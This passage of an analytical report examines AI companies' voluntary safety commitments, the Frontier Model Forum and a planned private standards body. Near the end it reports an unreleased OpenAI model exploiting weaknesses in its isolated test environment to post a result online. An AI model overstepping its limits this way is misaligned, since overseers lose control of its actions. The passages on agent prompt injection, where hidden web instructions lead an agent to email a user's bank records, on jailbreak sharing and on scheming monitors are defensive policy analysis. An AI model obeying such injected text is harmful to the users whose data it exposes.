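Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and applied them to all 16 companies. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the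 whole team settled the 117 on which they disagreed.

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 per cent. Anthropic had 80 per cent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. No other company scored above 53 per cent, and Apple came last with 13, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53.3 per cent, going by the results in the final published version. (Abstracts of different versions give figures from 52 to 54.)

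Companies did best on things that helped them sell a product or that they could achieve by joining a group.

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Shares information on risks through a forum | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |
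| Tests for every type of risk in the White House text | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |

OpenAI and Anthropic were the two companies that shared non-public information with the government. Both had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models.

The average score for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google met one each, which makes 8 points out of a possible 48. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but that does not fit the companies' scores.)

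The highest average score, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but it is misleading because half the companies made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues gave these companies all four points because they had nothing to label. Every company got another point for belonging to a large consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, even though it was unclear whether members shared information on risks there. Five points out of 30 is 17 per cent, so a score of 37 per cent, which several companies received, represents rather little activity.

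The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Factors other than the Forum's influence could explain this gap. Its members are large developers with their own powerful models, and the White House had written the promises with such companies in mind. A promise to protect model weights means little to a company that mostly uses other people's models. Some companies also earned a point for membership itself, because the Forum counted as a place to share information on risks.

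The first seven companies to sign also scored higher, averaging 69 per cent against 45 per cent for the eight that joined two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, some of the high scores reflect what companies would have done anyway. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show how much each company changed.

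### Why a zero may mean silence

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only the sixth of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information. A company could have an excellent programme for catching spies among its staff, say nothing about it, and score zero for both the programme and its results. It might have good reason to keep quiet, since a detailed description of its defences could help a thief.

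Wang and colleagues accept this, but argue that companies that make public promises should show the public how they keep them. They also think companies could reveal more without giving away anything valuable. Each of the three security indicators had been met publicly by at least one company. For instance, Anthropic disclosed that it had a programme against insider threats, and others could do the same without explaining how theirs worked.

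This is a good argument for more disclosure, but a score of zero is not evidence that a company broke its promise. The study measures how well companies can show that they kept their promises, so the 17 per cent figure is not the share of security work they actually did. High scores are also reason for caution, because the researchers relied on the companies' own documents and had no access to their offices, computers or staff.

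The researchers did reject some companies' claims. Meta said it had met its commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers had already counted that material under public reporting. Salesforce cited its rewards program for people who find security flaws, but did not say whether the program covered its AI systems.

Vague wording made the scoring harder. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without saying how. Meta received the point because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises define what counts as keeping them, vary with a company's role in the industry, and require regular public reports. Anthropic already had a web page that listed its commitments and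 what it had done about each.

### The Munich accord on elections, 2024

More than 40 countries were due to hold elections in 2024, and AI had made it cheap to fake a candidate's voice or face. On 16 February, at a security conference in Munich, technology companies announced an accord to deal with such fakes. Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok led the group, and twelve others signed at the launch, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). The total number of signatories later reached 27.

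In the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), the companies agreed to take eight steps "through 2024". They would develop ways to identify AI-generated material, assess their models for election risks, look for deceptive fakes on their platforms, respond to those fakes, share methods with each other, tell the public what they were doing, consult outside experts and support public education. The text is full of qualifications. Companies were "working toward" attaching machine-readable labels "as appropriate" and "seeking to" detect fakes, so a company could say it had kept its promises even if it had made little effort and achieved nothing.

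A year later the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, published *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), which reviewed what the companies had reported. They had been given three opportunities to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, the accord's own website in September, and a request from the Brennan Center in December. 85 per cent of companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half used either of the other two opportunities. Only six companies used all three: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. On average, companies reported on about two-thirds of the eight commitments.

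Some reports were more specific than others. Google told the senator about its election information panels and €25 million it had given to a fact-checking fund. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not describe what those teams did.

In the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the reviewers assumed that everything the companies told them was true. The review can therefore show influence only at the second level, at which members say they follow a practice. Many companies fell short even at that level. About two-thirds of the ratings for unmet commitments went to companies that had not submitted a report, though one of their promises was to keep the public informed.

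In their replies, some companies also cited one voluntary scheme as evidence that they had kept to another. Amazon's reply (Schrantz, 2025) listed the company's membership of the Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI. Google's reply, which the Brennan Center published alongside Amazon's, counted signing a later set of promises in Seoul as progress on the White House commitment to share information. Membership is relevant because that commitment included joining a forum, but signing new promises is weak evidence that a company kept its earlier ones.

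The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of a major election. This is weak evidence that the accord worked, because nobody knows how many fakes the companies' precautions stopped or how much difference those fakes would have made. The Brennan Center proposed that signatories of future accords pay into a common fund for independent audits, supervised by experts from outside the industry. Brokers already pay for FINRA's examiners in a similar way, though the law largely requires them to.

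### The Seoul commitments and the policies that followed

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies made more demanding promises, which the British and South Korean governments announced on their behalf. The UK government's list of the original 16 included most of the big American developers, as well as Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Four more companies joined later.

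The companies reaffirmed most of what the White House had asked for, and each promised to publish a frontier safety policy before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each policy had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

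Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. Six signatories had published no policy: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* adds that, of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

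The Seoul promise probably sped up the publication of policies. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, before the promise, but METR's first comparison, three months after Seoul, covered only three policies, and some companies published theirs just before the deadline. This timing is a clearer sign of influence than any of the White House scores, because outsiders can see both the promise and the policies that followed.

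Most of the policies work in roughly the same way. The developer describes a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. It then tests its models for that ability, usually before release and sometimes during training. If a model has the ability, the developer must protect the weights better and make misuse harder. OpenAI has two thresholds for each type of risk. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. To judge how much a model helps a novice make a weapon, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, so other companies' chatbots do not make its own models look safer.

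The policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research, but METR's count shows that they otherwise vary a good deal.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight of the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
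| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that tries to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Thresholds and a willingness to stop were the core of the Seoul promise, but signatories' policies include them less often than plans for updating the policy. Only six companies, 30 per cent of the signatories, had conditions for halting both release and development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the policies of the 16 original signatories and gave none higher than a B− and six an F, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

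These figures describe what companies wrote in their policies. An outsider would need access to a company's tests and internal decisions to find out whether it tests its models as its policy requires, or whether it would cancel a profitable release. All 12 policies include some form of oversight, which can range from a committee of the company's own staff to an independent review.

### From promises to legal duties

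In 2025 California passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and decides whether a model has reached them. Developers covered by the law can no longer legally go without a safety policy or ignore the one they have.

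The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more detailed about thresholds. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives companies a way to show that they meet their compulsory duties under the EU's AI Act. Company policies provided a foundation for both sets of rules and for New York's RAISE Act, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

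The most important effect of the voluntary policies may have been to show lawmakers what a safety policy looked like and that several companies had found it workable. The US government similarly wrote the offshore drilling industry's audit guidance into federal rules. The move from voluntary policy to law also fits the White House commitments, which companies had always meant to keep only until regulation replaced them.

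SB 53 has a weakness, though, because the developer writes the policy it must obey. A company that promises to stop training at a particular threshold takes on a legal risk that a company with a vaguer policy avoids. The law could therefore make policies more reliable but less ambitious.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated more complete frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also described the frameworks as having "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

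### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic made an unusually strong promise to pause the development and release of its models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, no longer included this promise.

Anthropic gave several reasons for narrowing its safety pledge. It argued that a company that paused on its own might make the world less safe because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It had also hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, but this had not happened. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. One executive told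 TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews of those reports. It also makes recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic has kept revising it, and the latest version listed in METR's *Published company policies* is 3.4.

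Anthropic's argument resembles the free-rider problem but goes further. A precaution at one of the ten plants still helped the other nine, whereas Anthropic claims that a pause by one careful developer could leave everyone worse off, because less careful developers would take the lead. A pause by a leading developer would do harm if the others copy its safety measures, but it might slow everyone down if they mainly race to catch up with its models. Anthropic has good reason to believe that others copy its safety measures, but that belief also suits its business, and there is little evidence to settle the question.

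The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change, though it calls the company's framework comparatively detailed and credits it with commitments to outside audits. Another objection to Anthropic's reasoning is that the company already had strong competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a commitment to pause only makes a difference when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic can still decide to pause, but other developers can no longer count on that, and they might have been more willing to slow down if they could.

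The change is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic agreed to in Seoul. The Seoul text allows companies to revise their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why, and Anthropic did explain. But the companies also promised not to develop a model whose risks they cannot control, and that promise has no exception for when competitors go ahead anyway. The signatories never gave anyone the authority to decide whether a company had broken it.

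## The Frontier Model Forum, 2023 to 2026

The Frontier Model Forum is a trade group in which six AI developers work together on severe risks from their most capable models. By the end of July 2026 it had published 23 papers on how to manage those risks. It also runs a research fund and a private channel through which its members warn each other of threats. There is no independent evidence that it has changed how any member behaves.

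### Six companies and a narrow subject

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023, the same month they promised the White House they would set up or join such a group. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, and the Forum still had six members in June 2026.

Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders' joint announcement, listed four aims, including support for AI applications that address problems such as cancer and climate change. The Forum's *Our mission* now lists three: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The Forum's main concerns are advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

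Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had also helped to found the Partnership on AI, but the two bodies differ in governance and scope. Non-profits hold half the seats on the Partnership's board, whereas member companies hold every seat on the Forum's. The Partnership has written about topics as varied as bail decisions and data workers' pay, while the Forum works only on severe risks.

The Forum's narrow subject leaves its members less to disagree about. Facial recognition divided the Partnership's members, but no developer wants its chatbot to help somebody make a virus. Engineers may also speak more freely about a weakness in a model when everyone in the room has a similar model to protect. However, the Forum has no critics among its members, so no critic can resign and tell the public why, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation did when it lost faith in the Global Network Initiative.

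In 2023 the founders promised that an outside advisory board, with members from a range of backgrounds, would help guide their strategy. The Frontier Model Forum later repeated the promise on its website, but its current account of its governance does not mention such a board.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) names the six people on its operating board. At least four work in policy or public affairs, and none runs a company. At INPO, the nuclear operators' safety body, by contrast, chief executives hear how every plant scored. A policy director who learns at a Forum meeting that a rival takes better precautions still has to persuade someone else at their own company to pay for them.

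Members' fees fund the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, or about $500,000 per member. INPO had about $1.5 million for each nuclear site in 2010, so the Forum could not afford inspections on INPO's scale even if its members agreed to them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets out what a company must do to join. The company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publicly acknowledge that they pose risks, and publish guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks. It must have safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". It must also support outside research and contribute money for at least three years.

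These conditions should keep out a company that only wants to look respectable, so adverse selection is less of a risk than it was in the chemical industry's programme. But the Forum describes no later checks and no procedure for expelling a member. The conditions are also fairly loose. In February 2026, Anthropic could drop its commitment to pause development and still meet the condition on safety reviews, which requires only that a review may delay a release.

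Several important developers are outside the Forum. They include xAI and Nvidia, which signed a White House safety commitment in September 2026 alongside four Forum members, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mistral and Zhipu, which signed the Seoul commitments, are also outside it, as is the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

No Chinese company belongs to the Forum, but a lack of capability is probably not the reason. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in June 2026 that leading foreign models were only about four to six months behind American ones (transcript in Hendrix 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). A model six months behind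 the leader would normally beat anything more than a year old.

These gaps in membership weaken the Forum, as similar gaps weaken the DNA suppliers' consortium, because somebody who wants help with a weapon may need only one capable model with weak safeguards.

### What the papers ask of a developer

The Forum's 23 papers consist of 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports, on subjects such as red-teaming, computer security and tests for biological dangers. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from November 2024, covers the frontier safety policies that companies had promised in Seoul six months earlier. It recommends that developers set their thresholds, tests and safeguards before they build a model. The thresholds can apply to the model's capabilities, its risks or both.

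Suppose a developer's policy requires added safeguards once a model can help beginners complete a difficult step in growing a virus. The developer asks 20 beginners to attempt a harmless version of the step using the internet, and another 20 to attempt it using both the internet and the model. If 2 people in the first group succeed and 11 in the second, the model has crossed this threshold, and the developer has to add the safeguards.

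That is a capability threshold. Another developer might prefer a risk threshold, which also accounts for how many people are likely to attempt an attack and how well existing safeguards would stop them. With the same test results, that developer could conclude that its filters already kept the risk low enough and release the model unchanged. Both policies would have the parts the Forum describes.

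The brief is therefore closer to a list of what a policy should contain than to a limit on what a company may release. It is still useful, because a developer that writes its rules in advance will find it harder to relax them when a profitable model is ready. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* similarly describes its planned papers as discussions of the trade-offs between thresholds and of when and how often to test.

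The Forum came closer to a common limit in May 2025 with a brief on biological risks. According to the Forum's annual report, the brief highlights an emerging industry consensus on one core threshold, the point at which a model's biological capabilities "may require further assessments and/or enhanced safeguards". Under that wording, a company whose model passed the threshold could run one more test and leave its safeguards as they were.

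Another brief, from March 2025, sorts the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: those a developer should share with the public, those it should share only with trusted experts, and those it should keep to itself. Restricting results makes sense because a detailed account of what a model can do might show an attacker where to start. But it also means the public may never see the results that matter most for judging whether a release was safe.

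Some of the Forum's advice on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, is more specific. In *The AI Security Landscape*, written testimony to Congress, Meserole (2026) warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out. An agent with all three might follow an instruction hidden in a web page and email the user's bank records to a thief. This attack fails if the agent lacks any one of the three. Meserole suggested separating them in higher-risk uses, while accepting that this makes an agent less useful. Outsiders could test whether a member's product follows this advice, but not whether a company follows guidance on its internal decisions.

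### Did the Forum lead or follow?

In its annual report, the Frontier Model Forum claims "a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks", its term for frontier safety policies. The dates give this claim little support. Anthropic published its policy a month before the Forum's first paper, and the Seoul promises came six months before the Forum's brief on what a policy should contain. By April 2025, when the Forum introduced its technical reports on how to put the policies into practice, 12 developers had already published a policy.

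These papers therefore cannot have prompted the earliest policies, though they may have improved later versions. The Forum's members could also have influenced each other in meetings long before anything was published. By METR's count in December 2025, five of the six members had conditions for halting both the release and the development of a model, compared with one of the six other companies with policies. This difference may only reflect which companies join the Forum. Anthropic, at least, had its conditions before the Forum gave any written advice.

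A formal standard might give the Forum's work more force, because auditors need a fixed text, rather than a list of options, to check a company against. INCITS, a US standards committee, is drafting one on managing risks from frontier AI, which Meserole cited as part of the effort to standardise safety policies.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's founders set up a fund for independent research in October 2023, with the Packard and McGovern foundations, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the fund at more than $10 million, and the annual report puts it at $12 million.

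| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 12 | 11 |
| Total | $4 million | more than $5.2 million |
| Average grant | about $333,000 | about $473,000 |
| Main subjects | Biological safety tests, dangerous capabilities, deceptive AI | Biological and computer security, AI agents, synthetic content |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists some of the second-round projects. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, is building monitors that look for signs of scheming using only an agent's outward behaviour. The California Institute of Technology is using AI to detect biological threats that mimic proteins.

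Two earlier grants paid for tests that other researchers can use. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, whose 322 questions combine text with images, including microscope images. They test whether a model can give practical help when an experiment with a virus goes wrong. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on the misuse of bacteria. These were still under safety review before publication when the annual report came out in December 2025.

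In 2023 the founders promised a "public library" of tests. SecureBio instead offers its questions to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. This is a sensible compromise, because if anyone could read the questions, a developer might train its model to fail them while leaving the underlying knowledge intact.

The virology test is the fund's clearest achievement, because outside researchers can examine it. But it reduces harm only if somebody acts on the results. The annual report does not name the developers that run the test before a release, or indicate whether any of them has delayed a model because of it.

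The fund has also lost some of its independence. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, originally administered it, and the Frontier Model Forum stressed on an earlier version of its website that Meridian did so independently. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. Representatives of six AI companies now oversee the organisation that awards grants for research on their own models. The change may also help explain why the Forum did not award the second round of grants until November 2025, ten months after applications closed.

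### How members warn each other

A trick that gets past the safeguards of one chatbot often works on others, so all developers benefit if the first to discover it warns the rest. The Forum spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what they could safely share. It also held trial briefings on findings that members had already published, including OpenAI's reports on people who misuse its models and several weaknesses that Anthropic had found. All six companies then signed an agreement, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (March 2025).

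The agreement covers three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines as follows.

| Kind | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety or security | Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round safeguards; harmful material planted in training data |
| Threats | Attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it | Likely attackers and the methods they use |
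| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with weapons, cyberattacks, acting without human control |

Suppose a researcher at one company finds a series of innocent-looking questions that leads its model to explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium. This is a vulnerability, so the company may send it to the other members through the Forum's confidential system. Their security teams try the questions on their own models. If the questions work, the teams can block them, add them to their safety tests, or create similar examples to train the model to refuse.

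Under the agreement, members may use the information they receive for only nine purposes, all related to safety or security. A company that learns how a rival's model became good at hacking can design a test for the same ability, but it cannot use the information to build a better product. The agreement also protects intellectual property, and the Forum designed it to comply with antitrust law.

Only the six members take part in the agreement, though the Forum's founding mandate also covers governments and civil society. Sharing is voluntary, so a company that signs can still withhold any finding.

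The agreement is likely to work better for jailbreaks than for early warnings about what a new model can do, though the warnings may be more valuable. A company loses little by sharing a jailbreak it has already fixed, and it can hope for one in return. But if it reports a dangerous capability, it may reveal how far ahead its next model is, or alarm officials before it is ready to talk to them.

### Two progress reports and no figures

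In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information of the kinds covered by their agreement. It mentioned collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols, but gave no example of a dangerous capability. The Forum had also used the channel to develop advice and test data for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It planned to try sharing information with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers.

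The update claimed that the information had "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer. Three months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document describes any of these improvements or gives the number of warnings members exchanged.

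Companies have good reason to keep the details of an attack secret, but totals would disclose little. GIFCT, the social media companies' group against terrorism, publishes the number of fingerprints in its database each year without revealing the videos. The Forum could similarly publish how many vulnerabilities its members shared, how many of those affected more than one company, and how long the other companies took to fix them.

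Most of the May brief is about keeping information sharing separate from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous and usually voluntary, and information can flow in any direction. Incident reporting starts with a particular event, such as a serious security breach, and usually means a company is legally required to notify a public authority. Incident response, which the brief treats separately, means containing the damage and recovering from it.

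The Forum argues that near misses and other early warning signs belong mainly in voluntary channels, because companies would tell their peers less if they had to report all of it to a regulator. It also wants narrow definitions of a reportable incident, written with advice from the companies that will have to report, and deadlines that leave time for proper analysis. At a workshop two days after the brief came out, the Forum said it was "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

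INPO makes much the same case for confidentiality, and the argument has some merit, since a regulator that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss a serious one. But narrow definitions and longer deadlines also suit companies that would rather not report. The Forum has fewer safeguards than INPO against members who stay silent, because it depends on what they choose to send, while INPO's evaluators can find what a plant's managers left out.

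### Antitrust law and the hearing in Congress

Meserole testified before a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026. Much of his testimony concerned adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival model's answers without permission. The copy can acquire many of the original's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole warned that foreign developers could use the method to catch up, and that criminals could misuse the copies if their makers released them openly.

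He also said that concern about antitrust law had made the members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all. The subject is sensitive because distillation threatens profits as well as safety. If six competitors agreed to refuse the same customer, they might stop someone from making a dangerous copy of a model, but they might also keep a new rival out of the market.

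Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies volunteer to the government. These requests are reasonable, but they fit a little awkwardly with the Forum's policy against lobbying. In his written testimony, Meserole promised not to advocate particular policies, then advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels, which include the Forum's own, "rather than creating entirely new channels".

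On the Forum's first day, a Fortune journalist, Confino (2023), suggested in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* that it might be the industry's first real lobby, and described it as a trade organisation that would try to shape new rules. The Forum is legally a trade association and has sent the US government five public comments, mostly on technical subjects such as testing. That is modest compared with the American Petroleum Institute's lobbying, and the Forum's members can lobby for themselves.

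Meserole also acknowledged that new AI capabilities had surprised policymakers three times in three or four years, though none had surprised experts. The Forum exists partly to prevent this, since its mandate includes passing information from companies to governments. Individual developers do brief officials, including those at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models by agreement with developers. But the government still had no access to the Forum's own channel 14 months after it opened.

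Democrats on the subcommittee objected to any system that depends on companies' goodwill. They mainly criticized a new executive order from President Trump that set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to powerful models. Delia Ramirez wanted rules with consequences instead of voluntary pledges. Seth Magaziner pointed to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic had given selected companies time to repair their systems before making the model widely available. Magaziner asked what would have stopped a less careful developer from selling a similar model to the highest bidder. The Forum could not have prevented such a sale, because it has no power over its members or other companies.

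### Looking for changed behaviour

The Mythos release is also a useful test of the Forum's influence, because Anthropic, a member, gave up immediate sales for the sake of safety. Magaziner credited Anthropic alone. Meserole, who had good reason to mention any part the Forum played, listed Anthropic's programme and a similar one at OpenAI as the developers' own initiatives. The Forum's discussions may have helped, but nobody has produced evidence that they did.

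The Forum clearly reaches the first of the four levels of influence, since anyone can read its papers, and it partly reaches the second. All six members have published safety policies and signed the sharing agreement, and the Forum reports improvements on their behalf. But its annual report does not list which members follow each of its recommendations, so readers cannot compare a company's claims with its conduct.

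There is no good evidence for the third level, at which outsiders confirm that members follow a practice because of the Forum. Its members scored high on the White House commitments, but they differ from the other signatories in too many ways to attribute those scores to the Forum. Evidence for the fourth level is even harder to obtain, since the disasters that concern the Forum are rare and it publishes no figures on smaller incidents.

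Researchers could still test the sharing agreement without seeing any confidential messages. They might find several jailbreaks that work on many developers' models, report each to a single member of the Forum, and then retest them all every week on every developer's models. If the other members blocked the jailbreaks sooner than xAI or Mistral did, that would suggest that the warnings were reaching them. The researchers would have to allow for differences between the companies' security teams, perhaps by comparing how quickly each company blocked jailbreaks that nobody had reported to a member.

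Such a test would cost little, but it would cover only the practice that members have most reason to adopt anyway. To learn whether a company follows its safety policy when a delay would be expensive, somebody would have to examine its internal tests and decisions. The Forum has no evident power to demand access to them. Three of its founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are now planning a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

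## The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, 2026

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a private body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to set safety standards for the most capable AI models. In September 2026, the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. They based the plan on FINRA, the private regulator of US stockbrokers. Unlike FINRA, which a public agency supervises, the Authority would have no government supervision.

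### Hassabis's proposal

The plan grew out of *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. Hassabis called for a US standards body that the federal government would oversee and industry would mostly pay for. Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate, had already proposed a FINRA for AI in April, and Google had included a version of the idea in a policy paper in June, as Thomas recounts in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026).

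The body Hassabis proposes would choose a set of benchmarks and decide what scores make a model "Frontier-class". Developers would hand over such models before release. Testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceived people or tried to get round its safeguards. Developers would help write the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Taking part would be voluntary until the tests had proved reliable. After that, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the United States, even if the developer was foreign or let anyone download the model. Less capable models would be exempt.

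Developers would submit their models "up to 30 days before release", so a company that submitted a model two days before launch would still comply. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes the period as at least 30 days, which would be much stricter.

A check before release can also come too late. Kahn reports that during internal testing at OpenAI, an unreleased model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its isolated test environment so that it could post a result online. Thomas would therefore require safety tests for models that a developer uses only internally.

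Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary", but did not say who would decide this. He told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped the body would be running before the end of the year (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)).

### How federal oversight dropped out of the plan

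The developers had a practical reason to want a regular procedure. In June an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating, under no established rules, for their release. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to offer its next model only to partners the government had vetted.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk praised Hassabis's essay. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who generally opposes regulating technology, thought the idea better than direct government regulation. Two months earlier, Musk and Sacks had helped Mark Zuckerberg of Meta persuade the White House to call off an order on the oversight of powerful models, according to Semafor. Supporters in government included Senator Dave McCormick, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) noted.

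The White House was already considering something similar. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. By mid-July the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). An earlier executive order had put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for AI-related cyber risks and given Wiles a part in deciding which models it covered (CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*).

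Zuckerberg then reportedly advised Trump against the plan (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). By the end of the summer, the administration had in effect shelved a draft order to create the body, according to *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Reportedly Plan a Frontier AI Standards Authority* (2026) from the Chinese news agency Cailian Press.

Accounts of the reason differ slightly. Cailian Press cites a lack of support inside the administration. In *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Push Ahead with an AI Safety Organisation*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information, Li Jia blames public opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. Li adds that the White House told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

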